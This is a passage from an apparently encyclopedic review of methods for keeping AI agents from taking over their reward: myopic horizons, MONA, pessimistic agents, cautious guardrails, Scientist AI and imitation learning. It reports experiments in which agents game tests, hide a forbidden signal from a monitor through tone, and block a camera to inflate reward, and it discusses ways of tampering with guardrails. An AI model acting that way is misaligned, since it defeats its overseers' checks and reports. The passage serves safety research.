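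Christiano objected more broadly that people who rely on answers that look good would soon fall behind competitors whose AI systems act freely in the world. Another commenter expected the owners of a boxed agent to remove the safety measures for the same reason. Cohen replied that owners would keep the measures if they believed removing them would wipe out humanity, and that BoMAI doesn't add to the pressure to build something more dangerous.

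## Agents with short horizons and no sealed room

An agent that sends messages, runs programs or moves machines can't do its job in a sealed room like BoMAI's. Such an agent can start taking control of its reward at any time, so designers have to rely on a short horizon to make this not worth doing. If an agent counts only a few rewards, giving up some of them to run an experiment is a large loss, so Cohen thinks the assumption that experimenting loses little reward fails for it.

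### Three meanings of myopia

Researchers use the word "myopia" for three different properties:

- **A short reward horizon.** The agent counts only the next few rewards, or gives later ones very little weight.
- **Myopic training.** The training algorithm makes an action more or less likely according to the reward for that action alone, whatever happens afterwards.
- **Myopic cognition.** The trained system doesn't care about later outcomes when it chooses.

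*Open Problems with Myopia*, a forum post on myopic agents, warns that myopic training does not guarantee myopic cognition. Language models show how the two can differ. Cohen told Hear This Idea that learning to predict labels could be seen as very myopic reinforcement learning, in which only the next reward matters. A language model's early training is like this, because the model learns to predict one word at a time. Yet it can write a coherent paragraph, because it has learned from paragraphs that people planned.

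### How short the horizon has to be

Suppose that honest work earns 0.8 per step. Intervening in the reward earns nothing for T steps, while the agent gains control, and 1 per step from then on. If the agent discounts each later step by a factor γ, honest work is worth 0.8/(1 − γ) and intervention is worth γ^T/(1 − γ). Intervention therefore pays when

γ^T > 0.8

This holds for any T up to 22 steps at γ = 0.99 and up to 223 steps at γ = 0.999. Designers can also lower the threshold by giving more reward for honest work. If honest work earned 0.95 per step, intervention at γ = 0.99 would be worthwhile only if the agent could complete it within 5 steps.

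T, the time an agent needs to gain control, falls as agents become more capable, while the horizon stays the same. Suppose an agent with γ = 0.999 would need 1,000 steps to gain control. Since 0.999^1000 is about 0.37, it does better to work honestly. If a more capable successor needs only 200 steps, it does better to take control, since 0.999^200 is about 0.82. Running an agent faster has the same effect if designers discount by clock time. With a factor of 0.99 per hour, a plan that takes 100 hours isn't worthwhile, but it becomes worthwhile for an agent that runs five times as fast and finishes in 20 hours. If designers discount by action instead, running the agent faster makes no difference unless it also achieves more with each action.

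Designers can also cut off the horizon completely after m steps. Honest work then yields a total reward of 0.8m and intervention yields m − T, so intervention yields more when T is less than 0.2m. With m = 10, the agent would have to gain control within a single step.

Neither method helps when T is 0. An agent that can cover the camera lens and receive a 1 immediately will do so at any horizon, as Africa and Ting's proof implied. A short horizon therefore works only against plans that require a sacrifice first, such as taking over the infrastructure that people would use to stop the agent. Those are the dangerous plans, whereas people can undo a covered lens by uncovering it.

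The calculation also assumes that the agent can't change when its episode ends. If a clock ends the episode, the agent may be able to stop the clock. With ten steps left, honest work is worth 8. An agent that spends two steps stopping the clock and then returns to work at 0.8 per step will have earned more than 8 after eleven more steps. With the clock stopped, slower plans for gaining control also become worthwhile. An agent that always adds up exactly ten predicted rewards, regardless of the clock, has no such reason to stop it. But if the agent learns from experience what ends an episode, it may not be able to tell whether the cause is the passing of an hour or the reading on the clock. Both hypotheses fit the data until somebody interferes with the clock, just as the distal and proximal models of reward both fit until somebody interferes with the reward.

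### Incentives that return through an outer loop

Even with a horizon of one step, an agent can learn to sacrifice reward now for reward later if another part of its training takes a longer view. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested this with a game in which an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous action. Its reward depends on both actions:

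| Previous action | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always adds 0.5 to the present reward and takes 1 from the next. An agent that counts only the present reward should therefore always defect, even though this earns it −0.5 per step and constant cooperation would earn 0. Cooperation is the bad result in this test because it means the agent is giving up reward now to improve its later position.

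A simple learning algorithm with a discount factor of 0, meaning it counted only its present reward, learned to defect. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst-performing 20% with copies of the best 20%. Each learner's discount factor was still 0, but one that had just cooperated was in a better position when the method measured its performance, so the method could favor cooperators. The researchers tried populations of 10, 100 and 1,000. With large populations and short intervals between replacements, the learners often learned to cooperate.

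Q-learning, again with a discount factor of 0, mostly cooperated in 10 of 30 runs even without an outer loop. The algorithm averages the rewards that have followed each action and usually repeats the action with the higher average. Cooperation therefore tended to follow cooperation, earning 0, and defection tended to follow defection, earning −0.5. This correlation could give cooperation the higher average even though cooperating didn't increase the immediate reward. This happened only from a specially chosen starting point. From other starting points, the algorithm always learned to defect.

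As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues moved the learners between copies of the game, so that a different learner received the benefit of each cooperative act. This brought cooperation close to the simple algorithm's level, though it still reached 20% in populations of 10 with the shortest interval.

The remedy failed in a more realistic test, a simulated news service with ten types of user and ten types of article. Recommending an article made users more interested in its topic, and users who disliked their recommendations came back less often. The researchers trained 20 recommenders to predict clicks, with and without an outer loop that selected the most accurate. The outer loop made users' interests change faster and further. When recommenders of equal accuracy were compared, it increased these changes only if their accuracy was above 60%, which suggests that weaker learners can't exploit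 the incentive.

These are toy systems, but the same mechanism can arise in ordinary practice. A company that trains agents on single steps and then keeps whichever version earns the most over a year is also running an outer loop with a long horizon.

### Approval in place of later rewards

A one-step agent is of little use for long tasks unless something tells it which steps will help later. In *MONA*, Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind get this foresight from an overseer. Their method, myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, trains the agent to choose the action a in state s that maximizes

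r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a)

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is the overseer's approval, a forecast of how much the action will help later, made without seeing its results.

Under the path criterion, the agent has an incentive to control the present state, reward and approval, but not later ones. It could still gain by misleading the overseer about its present action, but not by multi-step reward hacking, the researchers' term for setting up a trick that benefits the agent at a later step.

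The researchers tested MONA on Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, in two tasks with two steps each. Ordinary reinforcement learning and MONA used the same rewards. The only difference was that ordinary reinforcement learning also used the reward for the second step to train the first.

In the programming task, the model wrote ten tests for a problem and then a program to pass them. Writing correct tests earned reward, even if the tests were too easy. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent had learned to exploit this. For a list-sorting problem, it wrote the same test ten times, with a list already in order, and then a program that returned its input unchanged. The MONA agent wrote a program that sorted the list. It earned less training reward but did better on a separate set of good tests.

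In the loan task, the model summarized an application and then decided from the summary alone whether to grant the loan. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. With +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, an agent that doesn't use nationality can average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The ordinary agent scored above this while almost never triggering the monitor. It had learned to signal nationality through the tone of its summaries, describing the same finances more harshly for English applicants than for Welsh ones. The MONA agent scored about 0.4, and changing an applicant's nationality made little difference to its decisions.

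The trick reappeared when approval depended on results. In one version, a frozen copy of the model read each summary and made the decision, and the reward for that decision served as the approval. The agent soon learned to influence the frozen copy through the tone of its summaries. The researchers warn that a prediction market could cause the same problem. Traders who noticed the hidden signal would correctly forecast a high reward, and the overseer would approve the summary without knowing why it worked.

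### Blocking the camera

The third experiment is the closest to reward intervention. An agent moves around a four-by-four grid that contains two boxes and has a hole in its bottom left corner. A camera at the other end of the bottom row ends the episode when it sees a box fall in. The agent earns 1 for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 per step, with a limit of 50 steps. The designers want it to push in one box, but it can earn more by blocking the camera with one box, pushing in the other unseen, and then pushing in the box that blocked the camera. For example, it would earn 0.94 by pushing in one box in 6 steps and 1.84 by blocking the camera and pushing in both in 16 steps.

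The researchers calculated approval from a policy that delivers one box as quickly as possible. A position from which this policy needs k more steps is worth 1 − 0.01k. If the agent is 6 steps from finishing, a move toward the hole leaves 5 steps and scores −0.01 + 0.95 = 0.94. A move toward blocking the camera might leave 7 steps and score −0.01 + 0.93 = 0.92. The one-step agent therefore heads for the hole.

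When the researchers lengthened the agent's horizon, it blocked the camera more often. With random errors in the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to perform well, but even when the errors were large, the researchers could find a horizon at which it did the task without blocking the camera. In a version of the grid where blocking the camera took two or three boxes, longer horizons were safe. As in the discounting example, the horizon has to be too short for the quickest profitable trick, and the researchers acknowledge that designers outside a toy world won't know how long that trick takes.

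Another agent started from a policy that always blocked the camera. MONA trained it to stop in about as many steps as it took to teach the task from scratch, so the method does more than keep an agent from discovering the trick.

Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, reported the rates for neural networks in this grid world from results that the original team had released. He then trained his own agents on approval from simple classifiers, which had learned to predict whether an action belonged to honest behavior or to the trick. The last row of the table shows his best run with this learned approval:

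| Training | Tricked the camera | Did the intended task |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with exact approval | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval | 0% | 11.9% |

The agent with learned approval usually failed to do anything useful, so the absence of tricks is weak evidence that it was safe. Heath trained it for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and ran most settings once. Longer training might teach the agent the task, the trick or both. The good result with exact approval came from an overseer that already knew the right solution, and designers won't have such an overseer for tasks that are too hard for people.

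### Does approval bring long-term goals back?

Critics of myopic training, including the researcher Richard Ngo, argue that a far-sighted overseer reintroduces the problem. To score an action accurately, the overseer must estimate all its consequences. An agent that always picks the action with the highest score will then behave much like an agent with a long horizon. If acquiring money or computers is useful for the task, the overseer will approve of it, and the agent will learn to acquire them.

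A theorem in *MONA* supports part of this criticism. If the approval for each action equals the expected reward from acting optimally afterwards, the one-step agent's policy is optimal over the whole task. *MONA* presents this as proof that the method can perform well, but the theorem holds for any reward, including a badly chosen one. For example, if the overseer in the grid world had valued every box in the hole, the one-step agent would have blocked the camera.

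Defenders reply that small errors in approval do less harm than small errors in reward. Suppose a reward function gives some activity 0.1 too much reward per step. Over 10,000 steps the error adds up to 1,000, which could outweigh a penalty of 100 for a disaster along the way. A long-horizon agent would search for plans that exploit the error. If instead each approval score is off by at most 0.1, the agent will never choose an action that deserves a score more than 0.2 below the best one available. If the overseer gives a disastrous action anything close to the −100 it deserves, the agent won't take it.

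Critics answer that an overseer who can recognize a disaster could just as well give it a low reward. Defenders agree that an overseer whose approval was perfect could give perfect rewards too, but they think people are better at judging a proposed action than at writing a reward function that covers every outcome. They also accept that the overseer has to work out the consequences of possible plans, which ordinary reinforcement learning leaves to the agent.

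The defenders' argument is sound only for small errors. An overseer who is persuaded that a disastrous action is harmless has made an error of about 100, and a capable agent is rewarded for being persuasive. MONA also does not protect against tricks that fit into one step. In the programming task, for example, agents sometimes wrote programs that recognized each test and returned the expected answer. The researchers advise choosing steps small enough that no single one can do unacceptable damage, but concede that these might have to be very short for a strongly superhuman agent. The method also rules out brilliant plans that no overseer would have approved. In 2025 the researchers didn't recommend it for the systems of the time, whose tricks people could usually detect.

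Both sides agree that myopic training may not make an agent think myopically. In a report on AI systems that fake good behavior during training to gain power, Carlsmith argues that training on short episodes can make an agent more likely to develop goals that extend beyond the episode if the training is meant to produce long-term planning. MONA's approval is meant to produce such planning.

A system might also act as if it cared about later episodes even when it cares only about the present one. In an example from *Open Problems with Myopia*, pressing a button gives an agent a reward of 1 in this episode and takes away 10 in the next. An agent that cares only about this episode should press it, but it refrains if it believes that its earlier selves reasoned exactly as it does. If it presses, they probably pressed too, which makes its total 1 − 10 = −9, whereas refraining probably leaves it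 with 0. One commenter expected ordinary reinforcement learning to remove this reasoning if training included similar situations, but thought that selecting among whole policies, as population-based training does, could bring it back.

The *MONA* team's blog post describes a simpler possibility. A trained agent with long-term goals of its own might take a single action that commits its later selves to pursuing them. Training would give it no reason to do so, but the team can't rule out that the kind of agent that does well in training would also do this.

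## Pessimistic agents that assume the worst plausible case

An agent may count rewards far into the future and still leave its reward process alone if it judges each plan by the worst result it considers plausible. In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) defined such an agent and proved that, if it is pessimistic enough, it will probably never be the one to cause an event that has never happened before. Taking over its own reward would be such an event. Cohen expects this agent to violate the assumption that an agent rationally weighs the downsides of learning, because it ignores a possible benefit whenever a plausible world-model predicts that the benefit won't occur.

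### How the agent chooses

At each step, the agent does the following:

1. It updates the weight of every world-model by Bayes' rule.
2. It takes the most probable models, in order, until their combined weight exceeds β, a number between 0 and 1 that the designers choose.
3. For each policy, it works out the expected discounted reward under each of these models and keeps the lowest figure, which is the policy's pessimistic value.
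4. It follows the policy with the highest pessimistic value, unless it asks its mentor to choose the action.

If M_β is the set of models from step 2, and V_ν(π) is the expected reward of policy π under model ν, the agent chooses the π that maximizes

min V_ν(π) over all ν in M_β

In the example of the magic box and the camera, suppose the agent has three models. All of them value honest work at 0.7. They disagree about a plan to seize the camera and hold a 1 in front of it, which would leave the work undone and the number on the box at 0:

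| World-model | Belief | Honest work | Tampering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward is the number the camera reads | 0.90 | 0.7 | 1 |
| Reward is the signal in a wire behind the camera | 0.07 | 0.7 | 1 |
| Reward is the number on the box | 0.03 | 0.7 | 0 |

An agent that averaged over the models would value tampering at 0.97 and would tamper. At β = 0.95, the pessimistic agent also tampers. The camera and wire models cover 0.97 of its belief, so it ignores the box model, and tampering is worth 1 even in the worst case it considers. At β = 0.98, it must include the box model, which lowers the pessimistic value of tampering to 0. Honest work is still worth 0.7, so the agent works.

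The agent is therefore safe only if its pessimism, β, is high enough to keep the distal model in the set. Ordinary experience won't help, because it doesn't change the relative weights of these models.

The pessimistic agent also has no reason to run the experiment that would show which model is right. If its set of models includes the distal one, the worst case is that it gives up some reward for the test and gains nothing, however many steps remain, so it keeps working instead. Cohen and Hutter present this reasoning about tampering only informally, and advise readers to demand more rigor from reassuring arguments than from worrying ones.

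### Asking the mentor

Pessimism discourages exploration, so the agent relies on its mentor to try new things. To decide whether to ask the mentor, it picks one world-model and one model of the mentor at random, with probability proportional to its belief in each, and calculates how much reward that mentor would earn in that world. It asks the mentor when this figure exceeds its own pessimistic value by more than a random positive margin. If the two figures are 0.9 and 0.5, and the margin is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 2, the agent asks with probability 0.2.

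The agent also asks its mentor to act whenever every policy has a pessimistic value of 0. For example, one model in its set might predict that all reward will stop for good at midnight. This model fits everything the agent has seen, and at midnight it gives every action a value of 0. The agent lets the mentor act, receives a reward as usual, and drops the model. Cohen and Hutter assume that real rewards never fall below some fixed positive amount, which ensures that the agent asks for this reason only finitely many times.

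In the limit, the agent provably earns at least as much reward as the mentor would, and the probability that it asks the mentor falls to 0. As with BoMAI, the agent must start by assigning nonzero probability to the true world-model and to the mentor's true policy, and the proof doesn't show how long this convergence takes. General bounds on the reward lost along the way are impossible, because some worlds contain traps from which no agent can recover.

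The agent can also surpass its mentor. In one example, the mentor picks heads or tails by flipping a fair coin. Heads earns 1 and tails earns 0.5, so the mentor averages 0.75. Cohen and Hutter prove that, whatever the value of β, the agent picks heads more than half the time in the long run. An observer who counted the choices would eventually become 99% certain that the coin wasn't fair. A pessimistic agent therefore doesn't turn into an imitator as β approaches 1. (Designers can also build a pessimistic imitator, or use one as the base policy for a reward-seeking agent.)

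The argument that the agent can surpass its mentor on realistic tasks is informal. Roughly, an agent with β = 0.99 should be able to exploit any pattern that is more than 99% certain given its evidence. Cohen and Hutter suspect that people very often miss such patterns.

### Why the agent respects precedent

Let E be an event that has never happened, such as the agent's seizing the camera. The theorem compares the true world-model μ with a copy of it, μ_E. The copy makes the same predictions as μ until E happens, and then predicts a reward of 0 forever. Let w be the prior weight of μ, and let c be the prior weight of the copy divided by w. The proof goes as follows:

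1. Until E happens, μ and μ_E assign the same probability to everything the agent sees. Bayes' rule therefore keeps the weight of the copy at c times the weight of μ.
2. If the copy's weight is greater than 1 − β, the other models together weigh less than β, so the agent has to include the copy in its set.
3. On the copy, any action that causes E is worth 0. If some other policy has a positive pessimistic value, the agent prefers it. If none does, the agent asks the mentor. Either way, the agent doesn't cause E itself.
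4. The protection can fail only if the weight of μ falls to (1 − β)/c or below. Evidence can mislead the agent about the true model, but seldom by much. The probability that the weight of μ ever falls to a fraction f of its starting value is at most f.

The starting value is w, so the relevant fraction is (1 − β)/(c·w). With probability at least

1 − (1 − β)/(c·w)

the agent never causes E for the first time, at any point in its existence. Step 4 relies on a standard result about fair games. On average, the reciprocal of the weight of μ never rises. If it could multiply by 1/f with a probability greater than f, a gambler could expect to profit by buying it at the start and selling after the rise.

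The designers don't have to describe E or even think of it, but β may have to be extremely close to 1. If c·w is 10⁻⁶, 99% assurance requires (1 − β)/10⁻⁶ to be at most 0.01, so β has to be at least 1 − 10⁻⁸. At β = 0.99, the formula gives a negative number, so it provides no guarantee.

Letting the mentor act for a while first can lower the β required. Suppose c and w are both one in a thousand, and evidence from the mentor's actions raises the agent's belief in μ to 0.5. The agent can treat this as its new prior, so c·w becomes 0.0005 and a β of 0.999995 is enough. c stays the same as long as the mentor doesn't cause E.

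The bound does not depend on how capable the agent is. Cohen and Hutter also show that, while the copy is in the set, causing E can't be a useful means to further reward, because the agent values everything after E at 0. The protection therefore relies on the agent having no incentive to cause E, rather than being unable to.

### What the theorem blocks and what it lets through

The theorem applies to unprecedented events whether they are good or bad, so it covers the first cure for a disease as well as the first seizure of a camera. Designers can't simply pick a β that allows the cure and rules out the seizure, because the protection depends on c, which doesn't measure harm. If the agent favors short programs, c is larger for events that a short program can recognize. A β high enough to guarantee that the agent avoids a complicated disaster will therefore also rule out any simpler benefit,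 unless the mentor brings that benefit about first.

The mentor also has to be safe, because the theorem allows the mentor to cause E. For instance, once the mentor has covered the lens to clean it, covering the lens is no longer unprecedented. The theorem might still protect against a narrower event, such as covering the lens with a number, but that event has its own value of c.

The coin-flip example has a less obvious gap. It counts as an unprecedented event when the observer becomes 99% certain that the coin is unfair. With the pessimistic agent, this eventually happens with probability 1, so for β close to 1 the theorem implies that the mentor probably makes the deciding toss. The agent's earlier choices can therefore lead to a situation in which an ordinary action by the mentor causes the event.

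A program must also be able to recognize E from the history of actions, observations and rewards, within the time and memory limits the designers set for the agent's models. The program only needs to recognize the action that causes the damage, not the damage itself. But if the danger of releasing a chemical depends on a fact that leaves no trace in the history, the agent can't single out the dangerous releases, and the theorem could at most rule out all releases of the chemical.

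Nobody could run the ideal agent. Cohen and Hutter give an algorithm that approximates it, but it examines every possible future up to the horizon. With a discount factor of 0.99 and an allowed error of 0.01, it has to look 459 steps ahead. Even with two actions and two possible rewards per step, there are about 10²⁷⁶ futures to examine. Practical systems need a form of pessimism that takes less computation, and the theorem doesn't automatically apply to such a form.

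### Pessimistic reward models

Developers often train language models with a reward model learned from people's choices between answers. The reward model's scores are estimates, so a language model that optimizes them may find answers that score well but are bad. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes one common remedy, which is to lower the reward wherever the estimate is less trustworthy.

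The same idea is useful in offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from a fixed record and can't test its guesses. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) gives a version close to Cohen and Hutter's. This version chooses the policy with the highest worst-case reward across all reward functions in a confidence region around the best estimate.

Other methods apply a softer penalty. Many combine the scores of several reward models, and Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive a single formula for doing so:

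pessimistic reward = −k log(average of e^(−r/k))

Here r is the reward each model assigns, and k is the strength of the penalty for departing from the original language model. If two equally credible models score an answer at 0 and 1, the formula gives about 0.38 for k = 1. The result approaches the mean of 0.5 as k grows and the worst case of 0 as k shrinks. Another common rule, which subtracts a multiple of the variance from the mean, approximates the same formula and gives 0.375 for k = 1.

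*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) proposes training the reward model to give the policy's answers low scores while training the policy to raise them. The aim is a reward model reliable enough to optimize without a penalty for departing from the original language model.

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, tested pessimism on a method that generates many answers and picks the one with the highest score from a reward model. They trained a small network to predict the reward model's internal activity on typical answers. A large prediction error suggests that an answer is unusual, so they subtracted a multiple of the error from the score. For example, an answer with a score of 3 and a penalty of 2 would lose to one with a score of 2 and a penalty of 0.2.

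They generated up to 512 answers per question with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open-weight language model. The table shows the percentage of correct choices on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and on BIG-Bench Hard, a varied set of reasoning tasks. "Best" means the highest accuracy at any number of answers:

| Basis of choice | GSM8K, best | GSM8K, 512 answers | BIG-Bench Hard, best | BIG-Bench Hard, 512 answers |
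|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3 | 71.5 | 17.3 | 1.7 |
| Penalty alone | 81.3 | 80.3 | 22.9 | 22.1 |
| Both | 82.6 | 81.1 | 18.5 | 11.0 |

The penalty removed most of the damage from over-optimization on GSM8K, whose training problems had supplied the typical answers. Caution also helped on BIG-Bench Hard, but there the reward model was so bad that the best approach was to ignore it and pick the most typical answer.

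These methods handle uncertainty about how good an answer is, not about where reward comes from. Taking the worst case over several reward models protects against tampering only if at least one of them gives tampering a low score. If all of them were trained on the same past rewards and converged to a proximal model, the worst case would favor tampering as strongly as the average would.

### Cautious guardrails

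A separate system that checks an agent's actions can also be pessimistic. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) considers a guardrail that blocks an action if its probability of harm is too high under even one plausible theory of the world. The paper compares this to a committee whose members hold different theories, one of which is correct. A majority vote could miss a danger that only the correct member sees, but the most worried member's estimate of harm is always at least as high as the correct member's.

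Their guardrail ranks theories by probability and keeps a theory if its weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that theory and all the more probable ones. Suppose three theories have weights of 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03. The least probable gives an action a 0.9 probability of causing harm, and the other two give it zero. The weighted average is 0.027, so a guardrail that blocks actions when the average exceeds 0.1 would allow this one. With α = 0.05, their guardrail also allows it, because the third theory has only 0.03 of the total weight and is dropped. With α = 0.02, it keeps that theory and blocks the action.

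Bengio and colleagues prove that if α is less than δ times the prior weight of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the highest estimate in the set never falls below the true probability of harm. As with the pessimistic agent, this guarantee requires great caution when the true theory has a low prior weight.

An agent might also tamper with the guardrail's record of harm. One theory could define harm as what really happens and another as what the system records, and the two fit the data equally well until the record first fails. If α is small enough, the guardrail will probably keep both theories until then, so it can block the first act of tampering, provided the theory about real harm counts tampering as harmful. Once the record has failed, the evidence favors the wrong theory, which defines harm as what the system records.

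The researchers tested their guardrails in a game with ten actions of unknown value. A reward above a threshold caused an explosion and ended the game, so the most rewarding actions were also the most dangerous. With a small α, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely died but earned little. With α close to 1, it rejected few actions and the agent often died. At intermediate values of α, the cautious guardrail did about as well as one that used the average estimate.

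The game also shows that limiting the risk of each action does not limit the total risk, because small risks accumulate. If every action carries a 10% risk of explosion, an agent that takes 25 actions has a 93% chance of dying.

### Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposed Scientist AI, a system that explains and predicts the world without pursuing goals, and suggested using it as a guardrail for agents. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) presented a formal safety argument for the Predictor, Scientist AI's central component.

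The Predictor learns from a fixed dataset that separates facts from claims. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, someone says that global temperatures will rise by at least 1.5°C by 2035. The dataset records the speaker and the context, and the Predictor has to estimate whether the claim is true. Training never rewards the Predictor for what happens after it answers, so it has no reward signal to seize.

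Before releasing an answer or allowing an action, the system uses the Predictor to estimate how much doing so would increase the log-odds of a specified harm, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of that harm. If doing nothing carries a risk of 0.001 and acting carries a risk of 0.002, the log-odds rise by about 0.69, and a guardrail with a threshold of 0.5 would block the action. This guardrail is cautious because its threshold is low. It uses the Predictor's overall estimate rather than the estimate from whichever theory gives the highest probability of harm.

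The main theorem bounds the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor, one that underestimates harm often enough to allow a disaster. Bengio and colleagues group possible Predictors by how well they meet the training objective. Suppose that before training at most one in a million Predictors in any group is dangerous, and that training multiplies this share by at most 100. The probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor is then at most one in 10,000.

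The theorem follows almost immediately from these two figures, but nobody can calculate either of them in practice. To suggest how small the share might be, Bengio and colleagues imagine a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot that would have to misjudge 100 messages to each of 100 users. If 1% of Predictors made each error, and the errors were independent, only a fraction 10^(−20,000) would make all 10,000. But a single false belief, such as that flattery is harmless, could cause thousands of these errors at once. The theorem doesn't assume independence, so the share might still be small, but this calculation is weak evidence for that.

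The argument also doesn't cover misuse, honest mistakes due to lack of data, or the safety of agents built around the Predictor. It holds only if actions that each pass the guardrail don't add up to an unacceptable risk, which they can do in the exploding game.

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) argues that a weaker filter can't reliably block every harmful prompt to a stronger AI. If the guardrail is as intelligent as the agent, it is unclear why anyone would use the untrusted agent. One answer is that people want systems that act, and a Predictor only answers questions. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that similar mathematics can turn the Predictor into an agent with the same guarantees. According to a summary of the interview by Wiblin, critics doubt that the approach would be as sound in practice as in theory and think it may arrive too late to matter.

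Experiments with simpler guardrails illustrate some of the practical difficulties. In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had language models predict the consequences of proposed actions and blocked any that seemed unsafe. On digital office tasks, the guardrail raised the safety score of GPT-5.6-Terra, an OpenAI model, from 72.5 to 78.3 out of 100, but lowered its task completion score from 89.8 to 85.2. Averaged over four models, the guardrail used about six times as much text processing. On simulated household tasks, the share of runs that were both successful and confirmed safe rose from 20% to 33% for Gemini-3.7-Flash, a Google model, but fell slightly for GPT-5.6-Terra.

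Predictions of danger became much less reliable several actions ahead, but a guardrail would have to predict that far to detect a slow plan to take control. Some of the safety improvement remained when Zhao and colleagues deliberately corrupted the predictions, so part of the benefit may come simply from making an agent reconsider. These guardrails relied on one model's prediction instead of the worst case over many theories, so the results don't test the theorems about cautious guardrails.

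## Agents that imitate a demonstrator

An imitation learner has no reward to take over. It predicts what a demonstrator, usually a person, would do next, and then does that. Cohen and colleagues' 2022 article discusses imitation learning as one way to avoid reward intervention. In the example of the magic box and the camera, suppose the demonstrator is a technician who works 90% of the time, takes breaks the other 10%, and would never cover the lens. An accurate imitator does the same. Covering the lens with a sheet of paper would still change the number the camera reads, but the imitator doesn't use that number to choose its actions. It takes each action as often as the demonstrator would, whatever the result. The argument that an agent would intervene in its reward assumes that the agent picks actions to maximize expected reward, so it doesn't apply to an imitator.

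In behavior cloning, the simplest form of imitation, developers record what the demonstrator did in many situations, train a system to predict those actions, and then let it act alone. Other methods let the system ask the demonstrator for help while it works. Neither kind of system chooses actions for their results. An agent that uses inverse reinforcement learning to infer a goal from the same records, and then pursues it, is not exempt from the incentive to intervene in its reward. If a person fills the kettle nine mornings out of ten, an imitator will too, but an agent that has inferred a desire for tea may try to get tea in ways the person never would.

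### Small errors over a long task

A cloned policy makes mistakes, and a mistake can lead to a situation that the demonstrations didn't cover. Suppose an imitator goes wrong with probability 0.001 at each step, and every action after its first mistake is also wrong. It will average about 4.9 wrong actions in a task of 100 steps and about 18.8 in a task of 200, so doubling the length of the task roughly quadruples the number of wrong actions. If the imitator could recover immediately after each mistake, the averages would be 0.1 and 0.2.

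Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, describe a common remedy called DAgger. The learner acts, the demonstrator says what they would have done in each situation the learner reached, and the learner trains on those answers. The damage from the learner's mistakes then grows only in proportion to the length of the task, provided that any single wrong action does little harm if the demonstrator takes over afterwards.

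They also show that cloning can do better than researchers had thought. They penalize the learner by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the demonstrator's action. If the demonstrator always does the same thing in the same situation, the expected loss of reward is then at most about

R × ln(N) / n

where R is the largest total reward in one run of the task, N is the number of candidate policies, and n is the number of demonstrations. The older bound was larger by a factor of H, the number of steps. With 1,000 candidates, 1,000 demonstrations, and 100 steps worth up to 1 each, the new bound is about 0.69 and the old one about 69, ignoring constant factors. The proof assumes that the demonstrator's policy is among the candidates. For demonstrators who act partly at random, damage that grows with the square of the length is sometimes unavoidable. In experiments with a simulated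 walking robot and an Atari game, longer tasks did not widen the gap between imitator and demonstrator.

Results are worse when actions are continuous, such as steering angles. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that errors can then grow exponentially, even when both the demonstrator and the imitator are simple. An error of 0.01 that grew by 10% per step would exceed 1 after 50 steps. According to *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025), changing the learning procedure can't prevent this. The paper instead studies policies that commit to several actions at a time, and demonstrations that cover more situations.

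A bound on average loss doesn't rule out a catastrophe. An average loss of 0.69 out of 100 could mean that about one run in 145 loses everything.

### Asking when plausible models disagree

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, designed an imitator for a world that never restarts, like that of a driving agent with only one car to crash. It keeps many demonstrator-models, which are hypotheses about the demonstrator's policy, and updates their weights by Bayes' rule using only actions that the demonstrator chose. At each step, it does the following:

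1. It keeps only the more probable models, using the same rule and threshold α as the cautious guardrail of Bengio and colleagues.
2. For each action, it finds the lowest probability that any of these models gives to it, and takes the action with that probability.
3. With whatever probability is left over, it asks the demonstrator to choose.

The probability of asking is therefore

θ = 1 − Σ_a min π(a | history)

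where the minimum is over the models π that it kept. Suppose α is 0.1 and the imitator has two models of the technician:

| Action | Model A (belief 0.6) | Model B (belief 0.4) | Imitator acts alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Take a break | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Cover the lens | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

The last column adds up to 0.8, so the imitator asks the technician with probability 0.2. An imitator that averaged the two models would cover the lens 8% of the time, while this one never does on its own. If model A is right, the technician will work or take a break when asked. After the technician answers "work" eight times, model B's weight falls below the threshold and the imitator stops asking.

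Cohen and colleagues also simulated a travel agent who recommends restaurants to three fussy clients. The imitator started with about half a million models of the travel agent's habits. It asked for help about 487 times on average, or on about 4% of recommendations, and no client quit in any of 20 runs. At one point, its plausible models gave a certain kind of restaurant probabilities between 0.11 and 0.44. The imitator used the lowest, 0.11, while the true probability was 0.22.

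### What the bounds guarantee

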